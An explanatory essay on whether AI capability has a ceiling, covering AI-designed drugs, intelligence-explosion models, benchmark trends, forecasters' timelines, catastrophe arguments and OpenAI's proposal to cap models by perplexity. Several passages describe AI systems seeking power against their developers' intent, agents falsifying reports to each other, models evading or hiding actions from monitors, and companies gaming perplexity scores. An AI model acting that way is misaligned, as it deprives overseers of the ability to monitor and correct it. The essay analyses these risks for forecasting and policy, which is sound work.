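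On those figures, about 34 of every 100 AI-designed drugs would get through both phases, compared with 20 of every 100 ordinary ones. But each success would still take two and a half Phase 2 trials on average, probably because Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, which chemists understand fairly well, while Phase 2 also tests a theory about the disease. The samples are small, and Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that few AI drugs have reached trials. One of them, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS from Verge Genomics, did not get beyond an early trial.

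Rentosertib looks promising. In a Phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out on average 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on the placebo lost 20. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety.

### Whether better drugs would shorten the trials

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug twice as effective needs a quarter as many. At Insilico's expected rate, enrolling 80 patients would take six or seven months, compared with 26 months for four times as many. The Phase 3 trial would then last about 20 months instead of 39. Most of that time would be the year of treatment. A better-designed drug would still need that year unless an earlier measurement could reliably predict the result.

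Smaller trials also reveal less about safety. A trial of 80 people would probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, and a trial of 320 could easily miss it too. Testing can go quickly when a disease is common and governments are in a hurry, as it did for COVID vaccines. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Almost all of that time went on testing and manufacturing, so a cleverer designer could have saved only days. Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved such vaccines in about two months.

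Amodei forecasts that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. By "powerful AI" he means millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

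Part of the 25-year delay in the CRISPR example was a wait for data, which weakens the example. Biologists did not show by experiment that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. But the argument only requires many projects to run at once, not experiments to run faster. Amodei is even open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some steps have to happen in sequence.

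Rentosertib isn't evidence for or against this forecast, because Insilico chose the drug's target in 2019 with software far less capable than the systems Amodei describes. A drug designed by a 2026 model will not finish Phase 3 for years. The best early sign that the forecast is right would be a rise in the Phase 2 success rate, which would mean AI had begun to improve theories of disease as well as molecules.

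A critic on the forum LessWrong thinks Amodei is too cautious, objecting in the discussion of *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* that he seems to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei argues in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that diminishing returns will make the effect smaller than people imagine. His argument is reasonable where experiments limit progress, but less convincing where a smarter system would need fewer of them.

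### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Research may also slow because the easy discoveries come first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth in a field as the number of researchers multiplied by the progress each one produces. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists found rising effort and falling productivity everywhere they looked.

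The size of the decline depends on counting every doubling as the same amount of progress. A doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip, and a recent one adds billions, so the number of transistors added per researcher has risen enormously. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because economic growth is also measured in percentages. They also show that adding more researchers of similar ability brings less and less additional progress, which is only indirect evidence about what a much better researcher could do.

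Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers are far easier to multiply than human ones. Training more people takes years and costs a lot, but an operator could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year, enough for an 18-fold increase in a little over a year. Part of that growth comes from higher spending. If spending stayed constant and costs fell fourfold a year, as they estimate, the same increase would take about two years.

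One such increase would speed up research only temporarily. Suppose that a doubling in some field takes two years, and that the effort needed rises 18-fold over 20 doublings, roughly as it did for chips. If the number of researchers suddenly rose 18-fold and research required only thought, the next doubling would take six weeks, and each later one would take about 16 percent longer than the last. The field would complete 20 doublings in 12 years instead of 40, then return to its old pace unless the number of researchers rose again. That is still an enormous amount of progress, so the growing difficulty of finding new ideas is, by itself, a weak reason to expect little from AI.

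The weakness of the reply is that running more copies of a researcher does not provide more laboratories. Genewein and colleagues say that their argument covers only the thinking part of research. More computing power might allow more experiments in a field that relies on simulations, but it will not provide patients for medical trials. Genewein and colleagues add that better hypotheses could reduce the number of experiments needed, though they do not estimate by how much.

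### Money, factories and feedback

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) uses the Manhattan Project to argue that brilliance achieves little without resources. Los Alamos, where some of the world's best physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 percent of the project's almost $2 billion cost. About 80 percent went to plants that made uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone could not have produced the bomb.

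But the design work mattered more than its small share of the cost suggests, because the plants' output would have been useless without a working design. Better ideas could also have made the plants cheaper. The project tried to enrich uranium in centrifuges and gave up. Later engineers made centrifuges work, using about a fiftieth of the electricity of gaseous diffusion, one of the main methods the project used instead. That took years of experiments with materials and bearings, so time was partly the limit here too.

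Mukunda also argues that intelligence is most useful where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding and mathematics. People apply it there first, so the problems that remain are those where it is less useful. But one of Mukunda's own examples suggests that intelligence can also speed up feedback. The Wright brothers beat a better-funded rival to powered flight partly by testing as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which gave them quick answers that would otherwise have required building and crashing aeroplanes. Machines might find ways to speed up feedback in other fields.

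### Knowledge that no single mind holds

A different objection is that much of what societies achieve depends on institutions and not on any individual's intelligence. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make this case in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see markets, bureaucracies and democracies as ways for people with limited minds to solve problems together, all of which work by simplifying. When the price of copper rises, for example, a manufacturer has reason to use less of it without needing to know that a mine has flooded.

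Simplifying loses information, and people can exploit the loss. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Warehouse owners then mixed good grain with poor until it just qualified for a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. In Maoist China, officials exaggerated their provinces' harvests, the central government took grain based on these figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A superhuman planner might have noticed that the figures were implausible, but could not have worked out how much grain each village had unless someone went to check.

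Farrell and Shalizi add that much of officials' work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. During the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to weigh the army's needs against those of civilians. They quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht as saying that "you can't optimize a trade-off". They therefore doubt that current AI models or their near successors will be systematically better at such decisions than groups of people.

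Intelligence cannot determine how many tractors a tank is worth. But no human committee has a correct answer either, so this does not show that people would do the job better. Intelligence can also make the choice less painful. A better way of making steel would have given the board more tanks and more tractors.

An earlier article by Farrell, Shalizi and two others, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), describes the models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated. This description fits the evidence that human success depends heavily on culture, but it is less complete for systems that prove previously unproved theorems, even if their proofs rely on other people's work.

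### Organisations made of AI agents

AI agents could also form groups, which may solve problems that individual agents cannot. Genewein and colleagues describe fully automated companies, and markets in which agents buy and sell each other's services. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the distortion of reports as they pass up a hierarchy.

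Large groups of people benefit from specialisation as well as numbers. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether many copies of one model can gain as much. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote among them cannot correct. Developers could train or instruct the copies differently, but Genewein and colleagues regard much of today's specialisation among AI agents as superficial. Agents can also mislead each other, and those with something to gain could falsify reports, as provincial officials did.

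AI groups could plausibly replace much of the analysis and coordination that organisations do, but the parts that depend on people outside the organisation will be harder to replace. An automated drug company might plan its trials perfectly, but it would still need regulators to approve them and 320 people with scarred lungs to volunteer.

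## How assumptions about the ceiling change forecasts of AI

AI developers mainly need researchers and computers, and don't have to wait for patients as drug developers do. Forecasts of very fast progress start from the possibility that AI will soon be able to replace the researchers. Most of these forecasts include a ceiling, a point beyond which software or chips can't improve. The position of that ceiling greatly changes some forecasts but hardly affects others.

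### AI that improves AI

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes a feedback loop that could begin once AI does all the research on AI software. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which then improve the software again. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles.

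If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next one takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research as the one before and 1.19 times as long. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

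The table shows how long software would take to reach a near and a far ceiling if the first doubling of its efficiency took two months and the number of chips stayed fixed. The near ceiling allows 10 doublings, which make software about 1,000 times more efficient, and the far one allows 40, which make it about a trillion times more so.

| r | Time to the near ceiling | Time to the far ceiling |
|---|---|---|
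| 0.8 | 4.1 years | 901 years |
| 1.0 | 1.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.2 | 1.0 years | 1.5 years |

At r = 1.2, the 30 extra doublings take less than six months, so moving the ceiling barely changes when progress stops, but it makes the final software a billion times more efficient. At r = 0.8, software would not reach the far ceiling within the lifetime of anyone alive today. After ten years, it would be only about 23 times more efficient than software that had stopped at the near ceiling. Forecasters who think r is above 1 therefore need to consider how distant the ceiling is, while those who think r is well below 1 can mostly ignore the question.

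The model is too simple near the end. At r = 1.2, the fortieth doubling would take about 16 hours, but training a leading model takes about three months. Davidson and colleagues think some improvements don't need a new training run and that efficiency might eventually double every day or so, but they consider a leap to superintelligence within days very unlikely. Returns would also fall as software approached its limit, so progress would slow gradually instead of stopping suddenly.

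The larger problem is that nobody knows r. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Across that range, AI in the model above would take between five months and about 3,000 years to reach the near ceiling. They put the chance that progress would accelerate at roughly 50 percent through software alone, 75 percent if AI also designed better chips, and 90 percent if robots built the chip factories too. These figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The hardware loops would also start slowly, because new chips take many months to produce in quantity and new factories take years.

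### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues also estimate how far each part of the loop could go before reaching physical limits. They measure this distance in "GPT-sized" jumps in effective compute. Each jump is as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 1,000 times more effective compute.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute | GPT-sized jumps |
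|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² | 4 |
| Chip technology | 10⁶ | 2 |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | 10⁵ | About 2 |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | A further 10⁹ | 3 |

The software figure is the product of two factors. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top humans will take 10²⁹ operations to train. A person learns with about 10²⁴, assuming the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years. Software that learned as efficiently as the brain would therefore be 10⁵ times more efficient than that first AI, and they guess, with very wide uncertainty, that another factor of 10⁷ is possible. The chip figure assumes that technology approaches Landauer's limit. Current chip-making methods would allow a factor of only about 100.

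Newer models may already have used up some of this room. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If an AI matched top humans after a training run of that size, the remaining room in software would be 10⁹, or three jumps instead of four.

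The conversion into jumps is the weakest step, because it assumes that increases in effective compute will keep improving ability as much as they have so far. That is close to assuming that performance has no nearby ceiling. If performance on most valuable tasks levelled off after one more jump, the other three jumps would only make AI cheaper.

Another approach is to measure a skill against human researchers and extrapolate beyond them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does this in its model of AI progress for "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the version of the model fitted to recent evidence typically puts AI's research taste in September 2026 level with a median researcher's.

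Suppose, as a made-up example, that researchers whose research taste is one standard deviation above average get 1.5 times as much progress as average researchers from the same experiments. If each further standard deviation multiplied progress by 1.5 again, a system ten standard deviations above average would get about 58 times as much. But if the benefits of better taste ran out at four standard deviations, no system could get more than about five times as much. Studies of human researchers might establish the figure of 1.5, but they cannot show where the pattern ends.

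### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback loop of AI improving AI is strong enough to run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each gain in AI leads to a further gain a tenth to a fifth as large. At a fifth, an initial gain of 1 grows to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25, so the loop adds a quarter to the progress that would have happened without it.

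Naam argues that keeping AI progress at its current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that AI companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Since ideas get harder to find, faster research could produce only the same rate of progress. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

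This argument is about the strength of the loop, not the height of the ceiling. In the table above, progress at r = 0.8 slows down no matter how high the ceiling is. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, takes no position on the loop but expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

Newer evidence has weakened one part of the case. In September Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but by November METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, a much larger effect than that of a feedback loop that adds a quarter. But METR would not be surprised if the overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3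 to 3 times. A one-off boost from automating the easiest research tasks would also look like this at first, so the estimate doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

### What trend lines can show

Forecasters need a measure of ability that they can follow for years, but individual tests stop being useful too soon. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had scored 86.4 percent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent. The scores are levelling off because of this limit in the exam, not because the models have reached a ceiling.

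The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so a hard new test can separate models that do equally well on an old one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, with the speed-up starting around April 2024. Companies began to train models to reason at length at roughly the same time, so this new training method may explain the faster growth without any feedback loop.

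Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the index in November 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, the highest so far, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. If the two scores are comparable, that is a gain of 20 points in a year, compared with an earlier trend of about 14 points a year.

Like IQ scores, the index cannot show whether AI became twice as capable or 10 percent more capable. It is also poorly suited to finding a ceiling, because test writers usually need to know the right answers, so most questions are no harder than an expert can manage. A model that gets them all right might be slightly better than the experts or far better. Unsolved mathematical problems avoid this difficulty, but few other fields have unsolved questions whose answers would be easy to check.

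A steady trend is good evidence that models had not reached a ceiling on the tested tasks, but weak evidence of how much more they could improve. Epoch AI itself calls extending the trend line into the future a "naive forecast".

### When forecasters expect expert-level AI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. Both groups answered about six months before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and superforecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress.

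The AI Futures Project expects it much sooner. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their median dates were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

One of their methods starts from a guess that AI makes programmers twice as fast. The gain is the speed-up minus 1, so it starts at 1. If it doubles every five months, it will reach 19, a twentyfold speed-up, after about 21 months. That would be in May 2028, when the method assumes AI will be able to replace the programmers. The starting guess is uncertain because a METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low.

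In November, after METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, the group moved its forecasts to earlier dates. All its forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months before METR's estimate, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. The surprise may be a reason to expect faster progress, but it also shows that the model was wrong in some way the forecasters have not yet identified.

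The difference between the two groups' milestones does not explain the gap of about 20 years between their forecasts. The panel's strict milestone requires AI to excel in every non-physical occupation, including jobs that few people have tried to automate. But the AI Futures Project gives a substantial chance that AI will reach a milestone at least as demanding before 2028.

These dates depend little on whether the ceiling is far above human ability, because all the milestones are near the top of the human range. If the ceiling were just above the best experts, expert-level AI could still arrive in 2027, but it would then unexpectedly stop improving.

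### What arguments about catastrophe need

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on the ceiling to different degrees. In one scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single project gets so far ahead that its system can impose its goals on everyone else. This requires a ceiling well above the human level and progress too fast for rivals to match. If the ceiling is low, rivals can soon build equally capable systems, so the scenario becomes much less likely.

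Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes less about how far AI could exceed human ability. It considers systems that can make and carry out plans, understand their own situation, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. Carlsmith worries that people will have strong reasons to use such systems before they can reliably control them, and that some systems will seek power to pursue goals nobody intended. Carlsmith multiplied probability estimates for six steps in the argument and got about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, but later raised that estimate to more than 10 percent.

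None of those steps requires a system to be far more capable than people. Many fast copies with roughly expert ability could be enough. If an H100 can run one human-level system, as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain suggests, a gigawatt of power could run about 1.4 million such systems, ignoring cooling. Software 1,000 times more efficient could raise that number to 1.4 billion or make each copy faster.

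A low ceiling would still make this danger easier to manage. Inspectors could understand any single plan given enough time, and defenders could use systems as capable as those they were trying to stop. But people could not read everything that a million fast AI workers produced, and would have to rely on other AI systems to choose what to inspect.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a risk that requires even less capability from AI. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines become cheaper than people in all these roles, people could lose influence without any machine seeking power. The argument could hold even if AI's ceiling were slightly below the best human experts, because it requires only competent labour at a low price.

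### An agreed limit

If intelligence has no low natural ceiling, people could try to impose one. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* justifies the limits as a way to keep humans in control, but also argues that companies should keep building smarter AI.

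The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where it should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

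They suggested perplexity as a shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other techniques only make use of the intelligence this produces.

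Pachocki also published scores for OpenAI's models on code from the company that the models had not seen in training. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

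That range may be close. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take over three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

The same figures also show that perplexity can miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden acceleration in 2026 may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but the test set is small.

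Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own scores. According to 机器之心, the scores cover models going back to the first Claude in 2023, including three that Anthropic has not released. The newest model, from November, is well ahead of Fable 5.2 at predicting text and in overall ability.

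Kaplan first objects that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, predict text almost equally well, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of overall ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, a later reasoning model, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

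A limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue if perplexity reached a limit. Among publicly available reasoning models with equal perplexity, scores on the ECI still rose about 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies would put more effort into improvements that the limit didn't affect.

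Kaplan also warns that companies could easily make their models' scores worse without weakening the models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z will have infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable. Inspectors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

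Scores are hard to compare even when they are reported honestly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their errors per token are 1.0 and 0.77, so the second looks much better. Measuring the error per character on a shared set of texts would solve this problem.

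Perplexity is also an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, because models surpassed people at predicting text years ago. No one knows the lowest possible value, so a limit of 0.70 might be close to it or far above it.

Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, because even an incomplete one would provide more time and companies could improve it later. They worry most that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit stopped companies from using them. If the limit then ended or a company broke it, AI could quickly catch up with where it would have been without the limit. They would therefore also restrict research into better methods.

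Kaplan would add three measures to perplexity: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Researchers can measure the last two without estimating how much smarter than a person the model is. These two track dangers that could appear even if the ceiling is low, since a system needs only modest ability to hide its actions from an overworked inspector.
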